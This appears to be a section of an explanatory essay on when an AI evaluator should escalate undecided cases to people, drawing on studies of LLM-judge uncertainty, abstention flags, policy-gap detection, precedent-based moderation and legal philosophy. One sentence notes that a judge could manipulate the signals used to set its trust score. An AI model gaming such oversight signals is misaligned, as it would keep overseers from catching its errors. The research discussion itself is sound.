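If uncertain verdicts and undecided cases were mostly the same cases, an operator could escalate by whichever signal was cheaper. The refund desk suggests that they are not. The rows of this table show whether anyone has ruled on the question a request raises, and the columns show how sure an evaluator might be:

| | Evaluator confident | Evaluator unsure |
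|---|---|---|
| Settled | The seller admits fault, and the customer is on time and has a receipt | The customer has had an earlier refund and offers a bank statement in place of a receipt |
| Not settled | The customer's own AI agent files the request, and no past case involved an agent | The seller admits fault, but the customer has had an earlier refund |

In the top right cell, the repeat customer case requires refusal whether or not the bank statement counts as a receipt, so escalating the request wastes a review but does no other harm.

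The bottom left cell is the dangerous one. Suppose the agent returns an item late and the seller admits fault. The recorded factors match the late return case, so the evaluator approves with confidence. But the manager who approved the late return may have assumed that few customers would bother to file a claim, and an agent can file one for everything its owner ever bought with almost no effort. Nobody has decided whether the marketplace should treat agents and people alike. Comparing factors would not reveal this gap either, because under that test the precedent requires approval.

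The request from an on-time customer with a receipt and nothing against them belongs in the same cell, because no precedent decides it but it is easy. So high confidence cannot separate the harmless cases in this cell from the dangerous ones.

In real decisions, too, uncertainty and lack of precedent do not always pick out the same cases. At the Dutch driving office, copying the outcome of the most similar past case worked about as well where precedents forced no single outcome as where they did. In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared methods that measure an image's distance from the training images with methods that use the classifier's confidence. The distance methods were better at finding unfamiliar images, while the confidence methods were better at finding wrong predictions.

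### Disagreement and ignorance

An evaluator can be unsure because experts disagree about a case or because it does not know what they think. More expert labels help only with the second. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with this formula:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here p is the unknown share of experts who would give each verdict, m is the current best estimate of those shares, and y is the next expert's verdict. H is entropy, which for two verdicts is 0 when the experts are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among the experts, or aleatoric uncertainty. I(y; p) is how much one more verdict should reveal about the experts' views. It measures the evaluator's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two.

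To calculate these quantities, the method first has a language model predict the shares. A small regression then estimates how many expert labels that prediction should count as, a number that Lail calls trust. The regression learns from labels already collected. Its inputs are the judge's stated confidence, the variation between differently worded prompts, the number of labels on the case, and the distance between the case and others that experts have labelled. The method then adds the real labels to the prediction as if both were votes.

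Lail's formulas give these results for three invented requests. In each, the judge's prediction is worth two labels:

| Request | Predicted share for approval | Expert labels | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement, much debated | 50% | 10 approve, 10 refuse | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Seller at fault, earlier refund | 50% | None | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Filed by the customer's agent | 95% | None | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

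An operator who ranks by total uncertainty will escalate the agent's request last. Ranking by ignorance puts it ahead of the debated bank statement, where further opinions would add little. But this order depends on the low trust placed in the prediction about the request. If the regression weighted that prediction as heavily as 50 labels, the ignorance score would fall to 0.01 and the request would again come last. Ranking by ignorance therefore still requires the regression to detect that the case is unfamiliar, which is the original problem in another form.

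### Dice with known odds

To check the split against known answers, Lail invented 500 three-sided dice and gave GPT-5.6 Terra a description of each, ranging from no information to a strong hint about the odds. The judge predicted how 100 rolls would turn out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The method also received 0 to 10 actual rolls per die, which stood in for expert labels.

The two estimates measured different things, as intended. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error but only 0.08 with the actual spread of the die's outcomes, which corresponds to expert disagreement. The estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the spread.

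Stated confidence was misleading. In this table, error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities, from 0 to 2:

| Description of the die | Stated confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 90.9 | 0.53 |
| Weak hint | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Hint about the direction of the bias | 59.1 | 0.34 or 0.41 (Lail reports both) |
| Strong hint | 14.8 | 0.007 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information, and it had little confidence in predictions that were almost perfect. With no information it predicted equal odds, so its stated confidence of 90.9 may have been confidence that the die was fair. That would be understandable, but a threshold on stated confidence would still have passed the equal-odds predictions. Escalating the dice with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing dice at random.

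Lail's regression included a label for which of the four kinds of description each die had, and therefore how much information the judge had received, but refund requests do not come with such a label.

### A test on human disagreement

ChaosNLI is a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail started with between 0 and 10 of the labels for each pair, bought more for a tenth of the pairs, and measured how much closer the estimates came to labels held back for testing. Only the rule for choosing the pairs varied:

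| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. The difference was 6.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). However, ranking by ignorance was one of seven rules, and Lail had planned to test a different one, which ranked pairs by the expected benefit of one more label. That rule removed 12.7, and the interval for its advantage over total uncertainty includes zero.

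Ranking by ignorance also did no better than choosing the pairs with the fewest labels. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the regression treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels. Only the number of labels varied much, and the ranking mostly followed it.

A label count is a crude count of precedents, since it records how often people have ruled. The tie is therefore encouraging for methods based on precedent. On real human judgements, a simple record of what people had already said was as useful as the full statistical model, while the judge's own uncertainty was useless. But the labels in ChaosNLI all concern the same pair of sentences, so every past ruling applies. Refund requests rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator must first work out which past rulings apply, for example with the result model.

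The comparison is limited because a label, unlike a ruling, doesn't settle a question. Lail treats each label as one opinion from a pool and advises against escalating cases on which people really disagree, which makes sense when the aim is to estimate the range of opinion. But a marketplace whose managers split ten to ten on bank statements needs one policy, and another opinion won't provide it. Someone with the authority to settle the question should see it once. An operator could use the disagreement score to find such questions and send them to that person instead of to another reviewer.

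Lail acknowledges that the tests establish little. Only the dice experiment tested the whole method, and each experiment used one judge and one prompt design. The intervals do not apply to new items. A decisive test would need cases that vary in how familiar they are to the judge, with many labels on each, and Lail knows of no public dataset with both. The method also has no defence against a judge that manipulates the signals used to compute its trust score.

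### Letting the judge report a gap

A simpler approach is to ask the judge whether the policy covers the case. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let content moderation judges answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". At a refund desk, a judge would answer "inconclusive evidence" if the delivery date were missing, and "inconclusive definition" if the policy didn't make clear how to treat a bank statement. Their design sends cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers. When the definition is inconclusive, the policy is updated or the model is trained further.

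Bachar and colleagues tested nine models, all older than the current frontier, on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 videos in 12 languages. The judges abstained in fewer than 5% of cases. The researchers do not report how these abstentions divided between the two answers, or whether the policy really had a gap where a judge reported one, so the accuracy of the flags is unknown.

What they did measure is whether the flags help to predict mistakes. A second, much smaller model received the flags together with the judge's token probabilities and stated confidence, and estimated whether the verdict was right. The operator then escalated the doubtful cases:

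| Judge and material | Cost with best single confidence measure | Cost with all signals | Cost of trusting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | $132 | $38 | $127 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, texts | $122 | $77 | $127 |
| GPT-4o mini, videos | $37 | $22 | $42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | $51 | $40 | $42 |

For GPT-4o mini on texts, escalations fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900. The F1 score for predicting which verdicts were right, which combines precision and recall, rose from 81.3% to 94.1%. Two Qwen models and a Llama model gained nothing on videos. A review cost about 64% as much as an error in these tests, so escalation could save little. The savings could be quite different where errors cost more.

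Most of the improvement probably did not come from the flags. When Bachar and colleagues removed one group of signals at a time from the text experiment, removing token probabilities hurt performance most for most models. Removing the flags also raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini Flash-Lite models. The results appear only in charts, without exact figures.

A judge must also notice a gap to flag it, and a judge that misreads a rule is unlikely to identify reliably which cases the rule covers. Judges still have trouble applying policies that they can read in full. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models judge by policies supplied in the prompt. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main rule-matching score, and nearly all models did worst on unfamiliar policy frameworks.

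### Comparing the policy with its purpose

*When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by TikTok that looks for policy gaps without relying on a single answer from the judge. An agent first checks whether a video has a general problem, such as clickbait, based on the policy's purpose. For example, it considers whether people engage with the video out of real interest and whether the video is unfair to other creators. The agent then checks whether any of the written definitions covers the video. If it finds a problem but no definition that covers the video, the policy has a gap.

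In one case, users put "#teamwork" stickers on videos to attract likes and follows. The clickbait policy already banned false promises of interaction, but its definition did not mention this trick. Videos not covered by the policy definitions made up 5.3% of the clickbait test set and 4.1% of the disturbing content test set.

The coverage check was weak when the agent worked alone. Its macro-F1, an F1 score averaged over covered and uncovered videos, was 33.6% for clickbait and 65.8% for disturbing content. These scores rose to 73.6% and 71.6% when the agent could consult classifiers that TikTok had trained on human labels under the existing policy. If the agent finds a video suspicious but such a classifier does not flag it, the existing policy probably does not cover it. The agent was a small, seven-billion-parameter model, so a current model would probably do better. But these scores assume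 that the first step made no mistakes. In one error, the agent treated a new trick as covered, possibly because the phrase "save the video" appeared in both the video and the policy.

In live use, the average time from a new problem to a revised policy fell from 25.8 days to 7.7, and human review took 7.0 of those 7.7 days. Yu and colleagues found that classifiers trained under the agent's revised clickbait policy reduced views of videos with new problems by 14.9%.

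A refund evaluator could use the same comparison to find abusive requests that no criterion forbids. The recalled product needs the reverse comparison, because a rule applies to it but the rule's purpose does not. The evaluator would have to check, for each refusal, whether the customer had done what the rule was meant to deter. Yu and colleagues did not test the reverse comparison.

### Distance from past cases

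An operator can also look for novelty without asking the judge. In one of Lail's simulations, the judge's stated confidence was uninformative and the quality of its predictions varied with no visible sign. Ranking by ignorance beat ranking by total uncertainty by only 3.6 percentage points of the achievable improvement. Adding a mediocre signal of familiarity from outside the judge raised that margin to 23.5 points. Distance from past cases is the obvious candidate for such a signal.

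*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases to moderate posts about conflict between men and women on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A model summarises each post, keeping its most suspicious phrases word for word, and a second model turns the result into a vector. The system then finds the 16 most similar of 40,000 past cases. Each past case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its recorded label only if the new post meets that threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.

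This is a working version of escalation for lack of precedent, but Lu and colleagues do not report how many posts reached a person or whether those posts were new in any important way. Increasing the number of stored cases from 1,000 to 40,000 raised macro-F1 from 64.0% to 83.8%. They count a referral as a miss, so part of this improvement may reflect fewer referrals.

A judge can also be trained to measure how far a case is from its training data. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that compares two answers and produces two numbers. The first is an estimate of how strongly people would prefer one answer, and the second rises with the pair's distance from the comparisons seen in training. Like Lail's formula, this separates close calls from unfamiliar ones. The model was less accurate on pairs with a high second number,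 and sending those pairs to a stronger language model worked better than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. No people took part in this step, so the experiment shows that distance helps find errors, but not whether it helps find questions that need a ruling.

Distance fails in three ways that matter for stored criteria.

**New cases can look like old ones.** The agent's refund request may read exactly like a customer's. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance detects new inputs well when they are far from the training data, but much less well when they resemble it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537,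 barely better than chance. The training task did not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the classifier had not learned them. In *CaseLaw*, the summary keeps phrases that seem relevant to known risks, so a detail that nobody has yet considered relevant could be lost before the comparison starts.

**Settled cases can look new.** A refund request for an unusual musical instrument, written in rhyming verse, would be far from anything on file, although the late return case may settle it. Ignoring irrelevant features would help, and Li and colleagues found that this improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But they had access to the new images when they chose the features, and the best choice for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse. A general text embedding probably represents the difference between a person and an agent better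 than their classifier represented dogs, but it also represents many things that are irrelevant to refunds.

**Similarity does not capture the direction of a difference.** The shop with 11 complaints was almost identical to the trusted shop in precedent 1, but its case was undecided. With voting, several copies of one mistaken decision can also outvote a correct one. When Lu and colleagues raised the share of near-duplicates in the store from 0% to 75%, macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%.

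Averaging confidence and distance into one score would not remove these faults. Li and colleagues argue that confidence measures doubt about which known label fits, distance measures unusual features, and combining them still does not establish whether a case is new. Uncertainty and distance can even move in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that as models were trained with more conservative settings, their answers moved closer to the training data of the reward models that scored them, while those reward models disagreed more.

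### A combined trigger

It would be better to use the two signals for separate purposes. An evaluator should record its own verdict before it sees any precedents, because past cases affect a judge's confidence even when they do not settle the request. Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions moved the approval rate by 42.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A judge that has just read three similar approvals may therefore return the same verdict every time, which repeated sampling would measure as confidence.

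The full procedure could have four steps:

1. The judge reads the file without any precedents. It gives a provisional verdict, lists the factors present, and marks any factor it is unsure about. It also lists important facts that no factor covers.
2. A program compares the factors with the precedents and checks whether the unsure ones could change the result. For the repeat customer with a bank statement, they could not.
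3. If the precedents force no outcome or conflicting ones, the request goes to someone who can make a ruling. If the result depends on an unsure factor, that person first receives a question about the factor.
4. If the precedents force an outcome, the system looks for signs that something is missing. These include a contrary provisional verdict, an important uncovered fact, and an unusual distance from the precedents that decided the case. Any of them can trigger escalation.

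The signals would probably catch different requests:

| Request | Low confidence | Comparison of factors | Flag from the judge | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller at fault, earlier refund | Probably | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| On time, with a receipt and nothing against | No | Yes | No | No |
| On time, with only a bank statement | Probably | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Late, seller at fault, filed by an agent | No | No | If the judge notices the agent | If the embedding reflects the agent |

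The last row shows why step 4 has to cover forced outcomes. The design is also weakest there, because both remaining signals depend on a detail that nobody has told the system to look for. Each added signal sends more cases to people, so an operator might start with the comparison of factors, which should escalate fewer cases as rulings accumulate, and set the distance threshold high.

Researchers have tested only parts of this question. Lail combined distance and label counts in one score, but distance contributed nothing measurable on real data. Bachar and colleagues combined flags with confidence and lowered costs for most of their models. Yu and colleagues improved detection of policy gaps by letting an agent consult classifiers trained on the old rules. None of these studies included a formal comparison with precedents or measured which signals picked out the same cases.

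An organisation with good records could run that test by choosing a factor its managers already recognise, such as a recall, and removing it from the list along with every ruling that involved it. It would then run the evaluator on past requests and count how many of those involving the factor each signal sent to a person, and how many ordinary requests each signal sent as well. If the records are dated, a more realistic version would give the evaluator only the rulings that existed on the day before the first recall, and then the requests that arrived afterwards.

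## Can language models find the factors and draw the distinctions?

Before a program can compare a new case with a precedent, someone has to turn both into lists of factors. The Dutch police use hand-written rules for this, and researchers in AI and law traditionally read court opinions and marked the factors themselves. An evaluator that receives thousands of files a day would need a language model to do it. The model would have to identify which predefined factors appear in each file and, ideally, flag anything important that those factors don't cover.

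### Recognising factors on a list

Trade secrets law is convenient for testing whether language models can find factors, because CATO's 26 factors have settled definitions. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had a model write thousands of short business stories, each built around one factor. In one, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A second model labelled every story against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. In a blind check of 220 stories, human and model labels matched on 217. The sample was favourable because Zhang and Ashley had already discarded stories whose intended factor the models did not confirm.

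They then trained probes on the internal activations of three small open models. For every factor in every model, the best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the probes may have detected vocabulary rather than legal meaning. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best indicator both that a product could be reverse engineered and that the defendant had reverse engineered it. A refund evaluator with the same weakness might confuse a seller who could be at fault with one who has admitted fault.

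Real files are longer and contain several factors at once. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had models label US court opinions with factors from an expert list. The opinions concerned whether the police had enough reason to detain a driver they suspected of carrying drugs. Two simple classifiers then predicted each court's conclusion from either the models' labels or an expert's. The score was the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the two classifiers, the expert's labels scored 0.56 and 0.66, Llama 3 70B's scored 0.52 and 0.61, and GPT-4o's scored 0.32 and 0.41.

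This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because labels can predict outcomes well on average and still be wrong in a particular case. The models are also old. It is safer to have a model suggest labels and a person check them. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) reports that suggestions from GPT-3.5 helped experts label opinions of this kind faster without making the labels worse.

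### Finding a distinction and judging its significance

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested the comparison separately by giving models the factors instead of the text. They used 253 problems at each of three levels. Each problem paired a new case and a precedent, with four trade secrets factors in each.

At the first level, the model had to list every distinction. At the second, it received CATO's hierarchy and one distinction, and had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise that distinction and whether one could play it down. At the third, it had to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise but nobody can play down.

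In one example, a company lost the earlier case because it had taken no security measures. The company in the new case took none either and also waived confidentiality, but its former employee, the defendant, knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is a distinction in the company's favour. The company can emphasise it because nothing in the earlier case supported the conclusion that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, and the employee cannot play it down because nothing else in the new case supports that conclusion.

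| Model | List the distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Scores fall at the third level partly because a model gets no credit unless the whole set is right. One of the problems had four distinctions, and a model that judged each correctly 78.7% of the time, independently, would get all four right 38% of the time, close to Qwen's 34%. But the same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, far above its actual 23%, so GPT-5 also had trouble keeping track of the whole analysis. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a link in the hierarchy and treated a difference as significant although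 a lawyer could have played it down.

Most models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second level, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Long reasoning might therefore be a weak sign that an answer is wrong, but not for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more when it was right.

These language models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. More important for an evaluator, an ordinary program produced the answer key for all three levels by applying fixed rules, so this step doesn't need a language model once the factors and the hierarchy are recorded. The result model of precedent requires only the first level, which every language model tested passed.

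Models also have to understand what people write about precedents. If a manager's ruling rejects an old decision, for example, the evaluator must stop following it. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models passages in which courts discussed earlier cases and asked how the court had treated each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable category out of five for 79.1% of 239 citations, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. Flash also missed 9 of the 30 cases in which the earlier decision was no longer valid, and an evaluator with that error rate would keep applying many precedents that are no longer valid.

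Studies of whole legal analyses also raise doubts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that GPT 5.4's analyses of human rights cases had all the expected parts but little substance. Models judging those analyses agreed only weakly with trained annotators, so a second model may be a poor check on the first. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggle to tell whether a retrieved legal source is useful or misleading, and tend to trust false sources that look authoritative. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns that a citation in a model's reasoning is not enough to show that the reasoning relied on the cited source.

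### How a wrong list hides a gap

A program that compares factors perfectly can still give the wrong result if the model lists the wrong factors. Suppose the seller admits fault, the deadline has passed and the customer has had an earlier refund. The precedents don't settle this request. But if the model misses the earlier refund, the remaining factors match the late return case, and that precedent requires approval.

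A model can also invent a factor. The request from an on-time customer with a receipt and no earlier refund is undecided too, but if the model mistakes a cancelled order for an earlier refund, the repeat customer case requires a refusal.

Only the seller's fault and the earlier refund affect the result here, so a mistake about exactly one of them makes any undecided request look forced and any forced request look undecided. If the model reads each factor correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, this will happen in 9.5% of requests. The two kinds of error are equally likely, but only the requests that wrongly look undecided reach a person who can correct the list.

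Mistakes in the stored precedents do more damage, because they affect every later comparison. Suppose the model leaves out the seller's fault when it records the late return case. The precedent then becomes an approved late return with nothing in the customer's favour. The evaluator must now approve requests from every customer without an earlier refund, including four combinations of factors that were undecided. A search for contradictions would miss the mistake, because the altered precedent and the repeat customer case still apply to different requests. People should check the factors of each precedent before the evaluator stores it, which takes far less work than checking every request.

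*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this problem. The study used invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as insufficient income or a stable job. A model received the new application as a list of factors and the past ones as written descriptions. It first judged whether the new list covered everything in a past description. If so, it picked out the listed factors that appeared in the description.

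Under the formal test, a past case applies only if the new case has all its factors, whichever side they favour. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite said too often that a past case applied. After this mistake, the model can pick the past case's factors only from the new case's list, so it leaves out any factor missing from that list. That removes the difference between the cases, and the past case appears to apply. Even when a past case did apply, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time.

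The table shows how often GPT-4o's final prediction matched the formally correct outcome for 50 new applications of each size. Each cell has two figures because the formal test needs a default outcome, and the researchers tried both rejection and approval.

| Factors in the new application | Share of past cases that apply, on average | Model extracts factors, program compares | Model decides from one prompt |
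|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 24% and 46% | 54% and 60% |
| 8 | 25% | 74% and 66% | 46% and 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% and 96% | 18% and 80% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal comparison becomes more valuable as the number of factors grows. That may be right, but the model's bias toward answering yes makes the first row look worse and the last row look better. An application with all ten factors covers every past case, so a model that always says yes makes no mistakes. With six factors, it would be wrong about fifteen past cases out of sixteen. Most new cases at a refund desk will have only a few of the possible factors, so the first row is probably the more relevant warning.

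An operator could have two different models list the factors separately and mark any factor they disagree on as unknown. The program could then treat an unknown factor like the untested payment option in the police system. Comparing the lists would catch careless mistakes, but not those that both models make.

### Comparing whole cases

An evaluator could also skip the factors and let a model compare the full texts. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tried this with people and GPT-4 Turbo. For each new case, the system retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text embeddings. The person or model marks each one as a precedent or not applicable. The most common outcome among the chosen precedents becomes the decision, and the most similar case breaks any tie.

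They compared this with decisions based on written rules in two tasks. One was to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, where the standard was what the moderators had really done. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts were, where the standard was the average rating by people with similar experience of toxic posts. The version they published in 2025 reports these gains over written rules, in percentage points of accuracy:

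| Task and group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Comments on the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Comments on personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, for people who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, for people who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but the study is small, with human results based on one batch of ten comments for the coronavirus community and two batches for video games. The written rules may also have been a weak baseline, because community guidelines often omit norms that moderators apply.

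After marking the precedents, people also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than decisions based on written rules. The improvement therefore came from making people follow the precedents they had chosen, not just from showing them examples. In the community about personal conflicts, however, free verdicts were 20 points better than the written rules.

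The method has a serious flaw as a way to find gaps. If the person or model rejects all 15 past cases, the system still applies the outcome of the most similar one, even though the rejections indicate that it has no precedent. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also defined a relevant decision by "some similarities" between the comments and did not tell the model to consider whether a difference mattered. They included each past outcome, which could influence the model's choice.

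Escalating a case when the model rejects every precedent would be an easy change. Lu and colleagues' moderation system for Xiaohongshu (2026) does something like this when no past case is similar enough. But models may fail to report that no precedent applies. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested models on HYPO-style arguments and concluded that they most need to improve at following instructions about what not to do and at abstaining when they should.

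### Writing cases before they arise

*Case Law Grounding* needs a supply of past decisions, which a new evaluator lacks. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building that supply in advance. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many taken from a Reddit forum. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts their judgement depended on.

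One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data. The experts wanted to know whether any of the players were children, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the question that changed these facts. In one the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public would then rate five kinds of response to each variation, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and correct any variations that made no sense.

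Feng and colleagues report the workshops and sample variations but no public ratings. They did not test whether the repository improves a chatbot's answers, and they were still looking for a way to tell when it contained enough cases. Their proposal is still useful for a refund desk, because the experts asked about children even though the owner had not mentioned any. Managers could hold a similar workshop before launch, and one of them might well think of recalls.

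### Proposing a factor that is on no list

Gray and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the list of factors. They gave models 50 of the drug-stop opinions in batches of ten, with a definition of a factor and one example from trade secrets law. The models produced a rough list with many overlaps. A person who had never worked on such cases then refined the list, and models separately did the same.

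| List of factors | Score with Llama's labels | Score with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Proposed by a model, refined by a person | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Proposed and refined by a model | 0.24 | 0.36 |

These are Matthews correlations for one of the two classifiers. The human refinement seems to matter a great deal with Llama's labels but not with GPT-4o's, though the test set had only about 35 opinions, so neither difference is certain. The lists of factors are more informative. Six factors on Llama's refined list matched nothing on the expert list, and eight expert factors had no counterpart on Llama's. Some of Llama's factors, such as "Unusual Behavior", were too broad to be useful, and others applied only to luggage.

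Every refined list, including the person's, included the officer's training and experience as a factor. Courts mention this often, but it affects whether a judge believes the officer, not whether the driver's conduct was suspicious. A refund evaluator could similarly mistake any phrase managers often use, such as a polite remark about the customer's loyalty, for a factor in the decision.

Llama also proposed one plausible new factor, the use of disguise or deception. The factor came from a single opinion about a driver carrying two boxes wrapped in Christmas paper, which a state trooper said smugglers use to blend in. The researchers had not known about the passage. They think it could count as a new factor or as a special case of "suspicious luggage", depending on whether other judges have relied on it.

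This is encouraging, but the model read the part of the opinion where the court explained its decision, so a person had already picked out the wrapping as a relevant fact. A model could use this ability to search managers' written rulings for reasons missing from the list. But when the first refund request for a recalled product arrives, no manager has yet written that the recall matters, so an evaluator would have to recognize that without help.

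The credit card experiment is closer to that situation. To decide whether a list covers a case, a model has to check whether the case contains a factor that is not on the list, and both models too often missed one. They missed ordinary factors, such as a history of late payments, which should have been easier to spot than the significance of a recall. However, the instructions did not define "cover". Newer models might do much better if asked to list every fact in the file that no factor on the list describes, and then to say which of those might change the decision.

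## Why refer a novel case to a person instead of deciding it?

When rules and precedents give no answer, a judge still has to rule for one side, and legal philosophers disagree about what the judge is then doing. Their disagreement bears on whether a gap in an AI evaluator's rubrics has a right answer that a good enough model could find without asking a person.

### Three accounts of hard cases

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that judges apply a rule where its meaning is settled and make a choice where it isn't. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but as Caputo (2024) explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, people can argue about bicycles, pushchairs, an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, or a military truck that will serve as a memorial. Adding definitions doesn't end the argument, because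 the words in them are also unclear in some cases. In unclear cases, the judge must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives", with some social aim in mind, such as preventing accidents. The judge also makes a little law, because the decision then guides later courts.

Hart saw an advantage in leaving unforeseen cases open. People who write a rule can't foresee every situation, and they haven't decided what they would want in the ones they miss. Someone who later has the actual facts can decide better.

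*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares Hart's view with two rivals. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that principles still point to a best answer. His ideal judge first lists possible readings of the precedents and drops those that don't fit most of the important cases or don't state any principle of justice. The judge then picks the remaining reading that shows the community's law in the best moral light. Dworkin admitted that each judge would rely on a partly personal view of the law, and that some of these judgements would be "a matter of feel or instinct". Two careful judges could therefore disagree, but on Dworkin's account they would be disagreeing about what the law already requires.

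The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that judges mostly compare the new case with decided ones and go no further into theory than they must. People with different values can then agree on a result for different reasons, which Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, they may all accept that online services should treat children differently from adults. He also warns against reasoning directly from very general principles. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed the forced sterilisation of a woman on the ground of public welfare, and Sunstein blames the court for not testing that principle against closer cases. But he concedes to sceptics of analogy that a comparison needs some view of which similarities matter, so his method is weakest where the new case least resembles the old ones.

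Suppose again that a seller admits fault and the customer has already had an earlier refund, which neither of the marketplace's two decisions settles:

| Account | What the evaluator faces | What it would need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | A choice that nobody has made | A decision by someone who may set policy |
| Dworkin | A question whose best answer depends on past decisions and the values behind them | A check on its answer, if people are more reliable |
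| Sunstein | A comparison with nearby rulings | Agreement on the result and a narrow reason |

If Dworkin is right, a model that knew the marketplace's records and values well might find the answer more reliably than most managers, but on Hart's account there is no answer yet to find. Hart's account seems to fit the refund desk better, since two decisions about four factors are very little evidence of the marketplace's deeper principles, and two sensible marketplaces could answer differently. Sunstein's account is most useful for recording the ruling. Managers who agree on the outcome don't need to agree on a broad principle, and an evaluator shouldn't write one for them.

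### Are AI models like judges?

Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, have the same structure. Both use past examples and general language to control decisions in situations nobody foresaw. Caputo compares precedents to training data. Dworkin's first stage, fit, resembles pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a large body of text. His second stage resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer answers that follow a written list of principles.

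The early versions of this method did little to control what a model does when the principles give no clear answer. Anthropic's first published constitution, from 2023, drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity. Caputo reports that they acknowledged this leaves interpretation to the AI system. The model then exercises something like the discretion of Hart's judge, but its decision doesn't create a public precedent that others can read and follow.

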